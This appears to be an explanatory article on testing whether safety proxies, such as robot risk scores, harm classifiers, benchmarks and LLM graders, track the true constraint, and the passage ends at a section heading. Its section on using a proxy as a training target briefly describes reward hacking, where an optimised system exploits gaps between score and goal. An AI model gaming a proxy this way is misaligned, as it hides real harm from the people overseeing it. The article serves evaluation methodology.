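# Testing whether a safety proxy tracks the true constraint before deployment

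## What a safety proxy is and why it has to be tested

A safety proxy is a signal that engineers use in place of a safety outcome they cannot easily observe. It may be a learned cost in a robot's planning software, a classifier that flags harmful text, a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, or a score on a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for marking the answers). Medicine has long used similar proxies, called surrogate endpoints, with mixed results. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure because strokes take years to count. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs given accelerated approval in the United States based on a surrogate never receive full approval once trials measure the clinical endpoint itself. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable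 Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) points out that a treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient.

Validation is the work of checking, before anyone relies on a proxy, that it tracks the outcome it stands for.

### A robot that must not collide

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room full of cardboard boxes. The true constraint is the condition that has to hold in the world, which here is that the robot doesn't collide with anything. The proxy is the risk score that the planning software computes for each route before the robot moves. An outcome label records whether the robot broke the constraint in one case. The label has to come from somewhere other than the proxy, such as a person who watches the run and writes down whether the robot hit a box.

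Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation*, built such a robot with a single camera. A neural network takes two seconds of past images and a candidate plan for the next five seconds, and outputs a probability distribution for the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle along the way. The software condenses that distribution into a risk score r, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

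cost = w₁ × (squared distance from the goal, summed over the plan) + w₂ × max(0, r − τ)

The threshold τ is 0.005, and risk below it adds no penalty. Another network learned from demonstrations how to set the weights w₁ and w₂ for each scene.

This formula has no term for collisions, and the risk score was not trained on them. Its training labels came from a laser scanner, and a path counted as unsafe if the robot's centre came within 0.35 metres of an obstacle. That distance covers the robot's radius and a safety buffer. The score is therefore a proxy for clearance, which is itself a proxy for collision.

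The team separately counted real collisions over 30 runs in each of three box layouts. The robot collided in 7%, 3% and 0% of runs. An earlier planner, MonoMPC, which also minimises a learned risk score, collided in 37%, 23% and 70%. MonoMPC computes its score from the current image alone, and in one published example it rated as safe a path that passed 0.115 metres from an obstacle just outside the camera's view. The two planners differ in other ways too, so the score may not explain the whole gap. Nobody could have found this gap from the risk scores without counting collisions.

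### A classifier in place of harm to users

The outcome is harder to measure with language models. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to monitor psychological harm to chatbot users. Such harm depends on the person and may build up over many conversations, and a company's usage logs do not record it. The team instead built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, including claiming to have emotions, presenting the chatbot as better than human company, and promising to always agree with the user.

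Akpinar and colleagues' best detector reached a precision of 0.86 (86% of its flags were right) and a recall of 0.76 (it caught 76% of the responses it should have flagged), averaged over the eight behaviours. Both figures were calculated against the labels of a human annotator, who marked whether each response showed the behaviour. No one recorded whether a user came to harm. The figures therefore measure only how well the detector finds the behaviours, and the evidence that those behaviours lead to harm comes from earlier research. Akpinar and colleagues state explicitly that a single flag is not evidence that anyone suffered.

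### Why engineers use proxies at all

The outcome is often rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even those transcripts show only a potential for harm, because most of what users do afterwards is not recorded in them.

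Other outcomes arrive too late or are too expensive to measure, as death and advanced disease are in a drug trial. Some are too dangerous to produce on purpose. For example, it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot helps a novice build a weapon by letting the novice try. Researchers instead use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on these does not always predict what happens in real settings. One well-known benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which its developers describe as a proxy measurement of hazardous knowledge (quoted in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026).

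A planner has another reason to use a proxy, which is that it must choose a path before any outcome exists. Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues paired each of 278,518 recorded scenes with one expert path and 50 generated ones, about 14 million paths in total. They used laser clearance to label each path without having the robot drive it and risk a crash.

### Proxy chains

The robot's score and the chatbot detector both come at the end of a chain in which one stand-in replaces another. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety benchmarks in general have this structure and that a score can drift from real harm at each link. They reviewed 210 benchmarks, coding them by hand until new batches revealed no new patterns.

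Refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, shows why a safety proxy has to be tested. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each answer was acceptable, and it can be wrong. In a demonstration benchmark that Yu and colleagues built on adolescent mental health, the automated judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled answers. The prompts can also differ from real use. Of the 210 benchmarks, 68% test isolated single-turn exchanges, although people use chatbots over many turns.

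Then there is the mix of requests. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of prompts a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 80.6% of benchmark prompts for sexual content and 84.8% of those on violence and extremism, which look like similar results. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real requests and violence 0.79%:

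- sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115, or 1.15% of all queries
- violence and extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12% of all queries

Near-equal refusal rates go with a tenfold difference in estimated exposure. (WildChat is not a representative sample of users, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so the ratio matters more here than the exact values.)

The last link, from exposure to harm, is the one that benchmarks describe least. About 79% of the 210 benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. This suggests that halving a toxicity score would not necessarily halve the harm.

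The review found that only 38% of benchmark designers ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard outside the benchmark. It presents its exact counts as indicative. It also did not measure harm, so it cannot show how far any particular score has drifted from actual harm.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, proves that a detector can in principle match a proxy label perfectly and still rank every case the wrong way round on the behaviour that matters.

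### The statistics that validation needs

*Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. At 1 they rise together, at 0 there is no linear relation, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. A proxy can correlate well with a middle quantity that correlates well with the outcome, yet have no correlation with the outcome itself. If both correlations are 0.7, the correlation between proxy and outcome can lie anywhere from −0.02 to 1. The lower limit is 0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. The proxy therefore needs to be compared directly with outcome labels.

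The *false positive rate* is the share of safe cases that the proxy flags. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, but the two differ greatly when harms are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 76% of those while flagging 1% of the safe ones. It raises 76 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only 7% of its flags are right. The same detector would be far more precise on a test set in which half the cases were harmful. Akpinar and colleagues enriched their sample with positive cases because positives are scarce, so their precision of 0.86 does not apply to everyday traffic.

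A *held-out set* consists of labelled cases that were not used to build the proxy or choose its threshold. Without one, a detector can score well just by memorising the cases used to build it. Akpinar and colleagues used 70% of their human-labelled responses to set thresholds and kept the other 30% for the final evaluation. They also kept all responses from the same test scenario on one side of the split, so that the evaluation would not include near-copies of responses used to set the thresholds.

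A *confidence interval* is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The robot collided in 2 of 30 runs in the corridor layout, a rate of 7%, and the exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.8% to 22%. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the data don't show which side is better. When Akpinar and colleagues compared a simple detector with a more complex one, the difference in ranking quality was −0.005, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.054.

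A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no difference. In the corridor, the robot collided in 2 of 30 runs and MonoMPC in 11 of 30. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.01. In an easier layout the counts were 1 and 7, and p ≈ 0.052, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Thirty runs were too few to tell whether the planners differ in safety there, and a claim that they are equally safe would need a separate test.

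### Four uses of a proxy

The same score can be good enough for one job and useless for another.

Flagging individual cases is the least demanding use of a safety proxy. A moderator who reads flagged conversations needs violating cases to score higher than safe ones within one system. This property is called *case-level association* and is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violating case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is chance).

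Comparing systems requires *system-level association*, which means that differences in the proxy between systems predict differences in their violation rates. A detector that flags individual answers well may not meet this requirement. Suppose a detector catches 90% of violations in each of two chatbots. Chatbot A violates the constraint in 2% of its answers, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of its safe answers. Chatbot B violates the constraint in 1% of its answers, but its writing style causes the detector to wrongly flag 5% of its safe answers. The detector flags 2.8% of A's answers and 5.9% of B's, so B appears about twice as unsafe as A even though it violates the constraint half as often.

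Benchmark scores have a similar problem. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets from the HELM Safety leaderboard that might measure a system's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three, nearly every system passed nearly every item, so the scores barely distinguish the systems. On the fourth, HarmBench, statistical models with several underlying traits predicted the pattern of passes and failures across 81 systems better than any with a single trait. Two systems with equal scores may therefore be refusing different kinds of requests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that the choice of benchmark changed the ranking of the systems it audited, and that on one benchmark a rule that always answered "unsafe" beat five of them.

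A release decision depends on whether this particular system is safe enough with its actual users. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) distinguishes having a benchmark from having one that can validate a claim about deployment. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says such validation requires enough data, test inputs that resemble deployment, and results that generalise beyond the particular prompts. *PROXIMA* (2026), written about online experiments, asks how often a decision to ship based on the proxy would be right. It ranks getting the direction of a change right above a high correlation. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) uses a medical term, trial-level surrogacy, for whether a change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome. To claim that a new version is no less safe than the old one, the developer also needs an equivalence test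 such as TOST (two one-sided tests), which can show that a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

A safety proxy is hardest to use as a target for training or planning, because the system then searches for whatever lowers the score, including the score's mistakes. *Optimisation pressure* is how far this search moves the system from its earlier behaviour, and *reward hacking* is the system's exploitation of the gap between the proxy and the true goal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the divergence of the two under such pressure as a problem common to benchmarks and training rewards. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that conversations they flagged for moderate or severe potential to disempower users got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, which is a reason to be wary of user approval as a target. In Wang's robot navigation study, *Learning from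 World Feedback* (2026), collisions rose from 26% to 34% when the planner penalised its model's uncertainty as if it were risk. Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues froze their collision model while the driving policy trained on its score, so that training could not lower the risk score by altering the model, but a policy trained this way can still find routes that the frozen model wrongly rates as safe.

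| Use of the proxy | What has to be true | Test that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging single cases | Violating cases score higher than safe ones | AUC, recall and false positive rate on a held-out set |
| Comparing systems | Better proxy scores go with lower violation rates | Proxy differences set against outcome differences, across several systems |
| Deciding on a release | The violation rate in deployment is acceptable, or no worse than before by more than a margin | Outcome labels from the new system, in sufficient number; TOST for "no worse"; a forecast checked after release |
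| Target for training or planning | The proxy still tracks the outcome once a system optimises it | Fresh outcome labels at increasing optimisation pressure |

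## Stating the claim and collecting the true outcomes

A testable claim specifies the constraint, how the proxy will be used, the population of cases, the unit of counting, the threshold, and the result that would make the team reject the claim. "The risk score is good" can't be tested as written because it leaves out what would count against it.

### Writing the claim

Control engineers often write the constraint as a formula. Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, use

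P[h ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − α

The number h is computed from a whole run and is above zero if the system breaks the constraint. The threshold α is the highest probability of violation the team will tolerate.

The apparent risk can depend heavily on the unit being counted. If a planner chooses a new path 200 times per run, and each choice has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a collision, then about 18% of runs (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) end in a collision. Online platforms similarly choose between counting posts and counting views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest counts views because one post may reach nobody and another may reach a very large audience.

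The population has to include the system as people will run it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, object to tests that describe a scenario to a language model and ask what it would do, because an agent built on the same model reads a stream of emails, files and chat messages, has to work out which facts matter, and acts through tools. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Until it is settled, the labels for a claim about an agent have to come from running that agent.

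For the camera-guided robot, which adds no penalty to routes with a risk score of 0.005 or less, a full claim could read:

> If the robot runs planner version 1.4 and drives only routes with a risk score of at most 0.005, fewer than 2% of runs end with the robot touching a box or a wall. The claim covers runs of up to one minute, at walking pace, in office corridors that the developers did not use to build the score. A contact sensor on the bumper records whether each run ends in contact. The test team drives 300 such runs, chosen at random, and rejects the claim if two or more end in contact.

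The rejection rule comes from the binomial distribution. If the true contact rate were 2%, the chance of seeing at most one contact in 300 runs would be 0.98³⁰⁰ + 300 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.017. The chance of seeing at most two would be 0.060. The team accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a robot that breaks the limit (its *error allowance*, β), so it can allow one contact but not two. A robot with a true rate of 1% would still fail this test about four times in five, so the team has to calculate the number of runs separately.

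### Where outcome labels come from

Determining true outcomes from physical events requires the fewest assumptions. For example, a contact sensor registers a collision regardless of what the camera recorded. But physical runs are slow and sometimes dangerous, and a sensor can fail to detect light contact.

Simulation can supply as many cases as needed, including crashes. Lefringhausen and colleagues draw many versions of an unknown system that fit the measurements so far, simulate each one, and count violations. Their guarantee assumes that their model could have produced the real system. If the simulated floor has the wrong friction, running more simulations won't correct the resulting errors in the labels.

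For text, the true outcomes usually come from expert judgement, so the labelling guidelines given to the experts matter a lot. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety graders, labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions in the answer would not have worked. Those labels suit the constraint "does not attempt to help" but would overstate violations of "does not give usable instructions".

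Incident records document actual harm, but they arrive late and are incomplete. Pinterest's measured rates of violating content correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues point out that some users don't report material they sought out.

The cheapest source of true outcomes is a stronger model acting as grader. Dobi and colleagues estimate that this is about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, and they judge the quality to be comparable.

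### Auditing a grader and correcting its rate

A grader is itself a proxy because it predicts the verdict an expert or a sensor would have given, and its accuracy can vary with the kind of answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found graders better at recognising explicit violence than at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared graders with more than 6,000 human labels and found accuracy close to chance on answers that attacks had drawn from various models. Its human labellers saw only answers that another grader had already flagged, so the finding describes hard cases and can't show how often graders miss harm altogether.

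An audit has to sample answers that the grader passed as well as answers it flagged. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for audio-language models, contains a good example. Human annotators labelled 500 answers from five models, with and without the defence, without knowing which model had produced an answer, whether the defence was in use, or the grader's verdict.

| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
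|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The grader's *sensitivity*, another name for recall, is 183/186 = 0.984. Its *specificity*, the share of safe answers it marks safe, is 271/314 = 0.863.

If θ is the true rate of unsafe answers, the grader will on average report

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders:

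θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If this grader marks 20% of 10,000 new answers as unsafe, the corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) = 0.063/0.847, or about 7.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the reported rate is grader error. If the grader had marked only 10% as unsafe, the formula would give a negative rate, which in a sample this large would strongly suggest that the audited error rates don't fit the new answers.

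The corrected rate also needs a wider confidence interval, because the audit only estimates the error rates. With n graded answers, m₀ audited safe answers and m₁ audited unsafe ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 12%. About 95% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity. Having people label more safe answers would therefore narrow the interval, while grading another 10,000 answers would barely change it. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot audit first, then splitting the remaining human labels according to the errors it reveals.

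The correction assumes that the error rates from the audit also hold for the new cases. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail badly. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1 (*Youden's J*) was 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by J, so at 0.09 it magnifies any mistake about elevenfold. Using one model's error rates to correct both made the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. These were exam questions with known answers, but the same arithmetic applies to other tasks. A team comparing two chatbots should estimate J separately for each.

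When violations are rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones, so as a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. They also send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, because the grader's errors on a hand-picked audit set can differ from its errors on real traffic. The grader must be audited again after any change, which is one reason Yu and colleagues recommend recording its exact version, prompt and scoring rules.

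### When proxy and label share an input or a definition

A proxy and a label that depend on the same instrument can make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 test routes end in collisions, 30 of them with glass panels that neither the laser scanner nor the camera can detect. The laser labels only the other 70 routes as unsafe, and the camera-based score flags 63 of those. The score catches 90% of unsafe routes when measured against the laser labels, but only 63% when measured against a contact sensor that records all 100 collisions.

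A similar problem occurs when the same language model labels a detector's training data and grades its test answers. The detector is then marked correct when it copies the grader's mistakes. This also happens if the detector and the grader share a definition that treats the word "bomb" as evidence of harm.

The team can detect the fault by relabeling part of the held-out set using a source that shares no input with the proxy, then checking whether the measured association drops. Pinterest tries to prevent the fault by using its enforcement models' risk scores to help choose which posts to label, but never as labels.

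### Outcomes missing for the cases the proxy blocked

A route the planner rejects has no collision record. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard example, bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if the judge releases that person.

The missing cases can hide errors and even reverse the relation between score and outcome. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. The models predicted which of these patients would then receive a stent or bypass, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had no such test, the same models predicted serious cardiac events within 30 days with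 AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

Doctors also act on symptoms that an ECG doesn't record. Suppose 10% of patients have a form of heart disease that leaves the ECG normal. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 90% of those who have the hidden disease, because of their symptoms, and 10% of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by the ratio of the two testing rates:

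- among tested patients: (0.1/0.9) × (0.9/0.1) = 1, so 50% have the hidden disease
- among untested patients: (0.1/0.9) × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.012, so about 1.2% have it

Now suppose doctors test 90% of all patients with a worrying ECG. The rate of hidden disease in that tested group stays at 10%. A model trained only on tested patients learns that hidden disease is 40 points more common with a normal ECG. Its ranking reverses if this difference exceeds the added disease that a worrying ECG reveals.

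Schubert and colleagues used different outcomes for the two groups, so selection may not explain the whole fall. But as their explanation predicts, models trained on types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG kept AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, fell to 0.310.

A plot of label counts against the proxy score makes the fault easy to see, because the labels stop at the blocking threshold. Sometimes the team can collect the missing labels directly. An expert can read a blocked chatbot answer without any user receiving it, and engineers can simulate a rejected route or drive it slowly among foam boxes. If several reviewers with different habits handle similar cases, some will approve cases that others would block. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses those differences to recover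 part of the missing information.

Without such data, the team has to assume that, among cases with the same recorded features, blocked and passed cases have the same risk. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds a second requirement, overlap: every kind of case must have some chance of passing. A strict blocking threshold violates overlap, so the team can only estimate a range for the filter's recall. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 of 10,000 answers and nobody keeps them, while experts find 90 harmful answers among the 9,000 that passed. The filter may have caught no harmful answers or 1,000 of 1,090, so its recall is between 0% and 92%.

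The written claim about the robot avoids part of this difficulty because it covers only routes approved based on the score. It gives no evidence that the rejected routes were dangerous.

### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

A held-out case tests very little if a copy of it was used to build the proxy. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), a study of a widely used archive of time-series data, found exact copies of training cases in 17 test sets. In the worst one, 67 of the 180 test cases (37%) were copies. A classifier that labels all the copies correctly and gets 70% of the new cases right would score 81% on that set.

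Near-copies, such as two camera frames taken a moment apart or two prompts built from one template, are harder to spot. Splitting the data by group, as Akpinar and colleagues did with their test scenarios, keeps near-copies in the same part of the split. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that the driving dataset Cityscapes puts each city in only one part. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) splits its test of AI tutors by family of trap question.

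The right group to hold out depends on the written claim. Testing a claim about new corridors requires holding out whole corridors. If the robot will work only in corridors it already knows, new runs on a different day are enough.

To look for near-copies, the team can compare each test case with its nearest neighbour in the training data. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents, did this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. At least 99.7% of test instructions had a cosine similarity below 0.90 to their nearest neighbour, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Similarity doesn't show whether overlap helped the model, so the paper also evaluated a version trained on filtered data and found no systematic drop in performance.

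*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measures the damage from leakage as *evaluation inflation*, the AUC from the leaky procedure minus the AUC from a clean one. If a random split gives a much higher AUC than a split by corridor, the difference probably comes from testing on corridors that were also in the training data.

### Reusing the held-out set until something passes

Suppose six of the 300 test runs end in contact. An engineer lowers the risk threshold until the planner rejects those six routes, then counts the remaining contacts in the same data. The count is zero only because the engineer chose the threshold using the outcomes of these same runs.

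Lefringhausen and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has used the validation scenarios to design or adapt the controller. Their binomial calculation treats each scenario as a new draw with the same unknown chance of violation. If the controller has been fitted to those scenarios, they no longer meet this condition, and the stated error allowance is invalid.

Even with fresh data for each attempt, a dangerous system can pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does grows with each new candidate. Suppose five candidates all have a true contact rate of 2%, and each must finish 300 fresh runs with at most one contact. Each passes with probability 0.017, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.017)⁵, or about 8%, which is more than the 5% the team had allowed.

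The team can account for repeated attempts by fixing their maximum number in advance and dividing the total allowed chance of passing an unsafe candidate among them. With a total of 0.05, each of five attempts gets 0.01. At a true contact rate of 2%, the chance of at most one contact in 300 runs is 0.017, which is now too high, while the chance of none is about 0.002 (0.98³⁰⁰). A candidate must therefore complete all 300 runs without contact to pass. The chance that any unsafe candidate passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the team may choose any passing candidate without another correction.

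A new validation set is easy to generate in simulation, and Lefringhausen and colleagues generate one for each attempt. Collecting five sets of 300 physical runs is much harder. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a partial solution. An algorithm answers the analyst's queries about the held-out data and limits how much each answer reveals. Without such an algorithm, the simplest check for overuse is to run the chosen system once on cases that nobody has seen. A clearly worse result than on the old set suggests overfitting.

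### Sampling near the boundary and weighting back

Most randomly chosen routes are clearly safe, so the team learns little about where the score fails by labelling them. The team can instead label more routes close to the threshold, as long as it knows each route's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards.

Suppose the planner has approved 10,000 routes, 9,000 with a risk score below 0.003 and 1,000 between 0.003 and 0.005. The team drives 150 from each group and records no contacts in the first and six in the second. The raw rate is 6/300, or 2%. But each low-score run stands for 60 routes and each run near the threshold for about 6.7, so the weighted rate is

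0.9 × 0/150 + 0.1 × 6/150 = 0.4%

Pinterest uses the same principle with finer weights. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, plus a small constant that gives low-scoring posts a chance of being sampled. Pinterest then divides each sampled post's contribution to the estimate by its selection probability. In production, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels as when they sampled by views alone.

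A poor risk score makes this method less efficient but does not make the estimate wrong. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, severe deterioration of the score widened the confidence interval by 63% but left bias below 0.3%. Favouring high scores too heavily in sampling widened the interval more. Weighting the sampling by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Weighting it by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score did, because a few rarely sampled posts then had very large weights in the estimate.

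The robot example has the same weakness. One contact among the 150 low-score runs would add 0.9 × 1/150, or 0.6 percentage points, and more than double the estimate. The team can't leave out low-score routes, because contacts that the proxy confidently missed are the most important ones to find in a safety test. It also has to replace the rule of "two or more contacts in 300", which works only when every route has the same chance of selection. For a weighted sample, the team must calculate the interval from the weights, or from a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples the labelled runs within each group. It must also use the same weights when calculating recall or false positive rates from these runs.

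## Measuring how well the proxy separates safe from unsafe cases

Each case in the held-out set now has a proxy score and an outcome label. Several measures can summarise how well the scores track the labels, and the same proxy can look excellent by one and poor by another.

### The measures

*Pearson correlation* applies to a yes/no label if violations count as 1 and safe cases as 0. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's ρ, replaces each value with its position in the ordering, so rescaling the score doesn't change the correlation as long as the order stays the same.

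The *AUC* is the share of violating–safe pairs that the score puts in the right order, with ties counting as half. It doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over all thresholds, including some that nobody would use.

Suppose two detectors both have an AUC of 0.80. Detector A scores 60% of violations above every safe case, and scores the rest no differently from safe cases. Detector B spreads all violations evenly among the highest-scoring 40% of safe cases. If the team can tolerate false alarms on 1% of safe cases, A catches about 60% of violations and B catches 2.5%. If the team can tolerate 40%, A catches 76% and B catches all of them.

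The *detection rate at a fixed false positive rate* shows this difference directly. The team decides how many false alarms it can accept, finds the threshold that produces them, and measures the share of violations that score above it. This requires many safe cases, because with only 200, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the two highest-scoring safe cases.

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed rate of violations, so that about 10% of the cases with a score of 0.10 are violations. If violations become rarer, that share falls, and the team has to recalibrate the score. A calibrated score can still be useless for separating safe from unsafe cases. If 1% of cases are violations, a score of 0.01 for every case is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

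The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, is a common but misleading measure of calibration. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) splits it into a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.955, while that of the calibration error alone was 0.20.

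| Measure | Changes with the share of violations? | What it misses | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson or rank correlation | Yes | The size of errors, and the number of false alarms | Comparing proxies on the same cases, or predicting a continuous quantity such as clearance |
| AUC | No | Performance at the threshold in use | Ordering cases for review |
| Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate | No | How many of the flags are right | Filters and blocking thresholds |
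| Precision | Yes | Violations that were never flagged | Planning reviewers' work |
| Calibration | Yes | Whether the score separates cases at all | Scores that enter a cost or forecast as probabilities |

The "No" entries assume that only the number of violations changes. If new violations are harder to spot than the old ones, every measure in the table gets worse.

### One detector at different base rates

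The *base rate* is the share of cases that violate the constraint. Suppose a detector catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of safe cases. Among 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, there are 100 violations and 9,900 safe cases, so the detector correctly flags 90 violations and wrongly flags 495 safe cases. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

When both the flag and the label are yes/no, the Pearson correlation is

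r = (detection rate − false positive rate) × √( b(1 − b) / (f(1 − f)) )

where b is the base rate and f is the share of all cases flagged. Here f is 585/10,000, and r = 0.85 × √(0.0099/0.0551) ≈ 0.36.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.36 | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 0.12 | 0.925 |

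The detector is the same in all three rows, but a rule that accepts any proxy with a correlation above 0.3 would accept it at a base rate of 1% and reject it at 0.1%. A correlation cut-off is therefore meaningless without a stated base rate.

Rank correlation has the same problem because it depends on the base rate of violations, b. For a score without ties, the rank correlation with a yes/no label is (AUC − 0.5) × √(12b(1 − b)). At a base rate of 1%, even a perfect score, which ranks every violation above every safe case, has a rank correlation of only 0.17.

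*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of a standard for accepting harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones. That may work for performance scores that vary smoothly. But if R² is the squared correlation, the detector above would fail this standard at a base rate of 1% (R² = 0.13) and pass it at 50% (R² = 0.72). The cut-offs proposed in Wang's navigation study also need to be checked at different base rates. It's safer to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate, then calculate the precision at the base rate expected in deployment.

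F1, which combines precision and recall, also depends on the base rate, and it doesn't directly count safe cases that are correctly passed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* shows that always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), where b is the share of cases that are unsafe. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge records of AI agents' actions, 52.7% of records are unsafe, so this rule scores 0.690. o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe cases, is 0.5.

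### Correlation is not agreement

A proxy can correlate perfectly with the true constraint and still approve unsafe cases. Suppose the robot's software predicts the smallest distance to an obstacle on each route, and every prediction is 0.20 metres too large. The correlation between predicted and measured distance is exactly 1, but if the minimum allowed distance is 0.35 metres, the software will approve routes that pass only 0.15 metres from a box. If forecast and realised violation rates have a correlation of 0.91, every forecast could still be roughly half the true rate.

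To measure agreement, the team subtracts the true value from the predicted value in each case, then reports the average and spread of the differences. If the differences average 0.20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, and roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 0.10 and 0.30 metres. A constant error is easy to correct once the team has found it, but a wide spread means the planner needs a larger safety buffer.

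### Pooling different groups of cases

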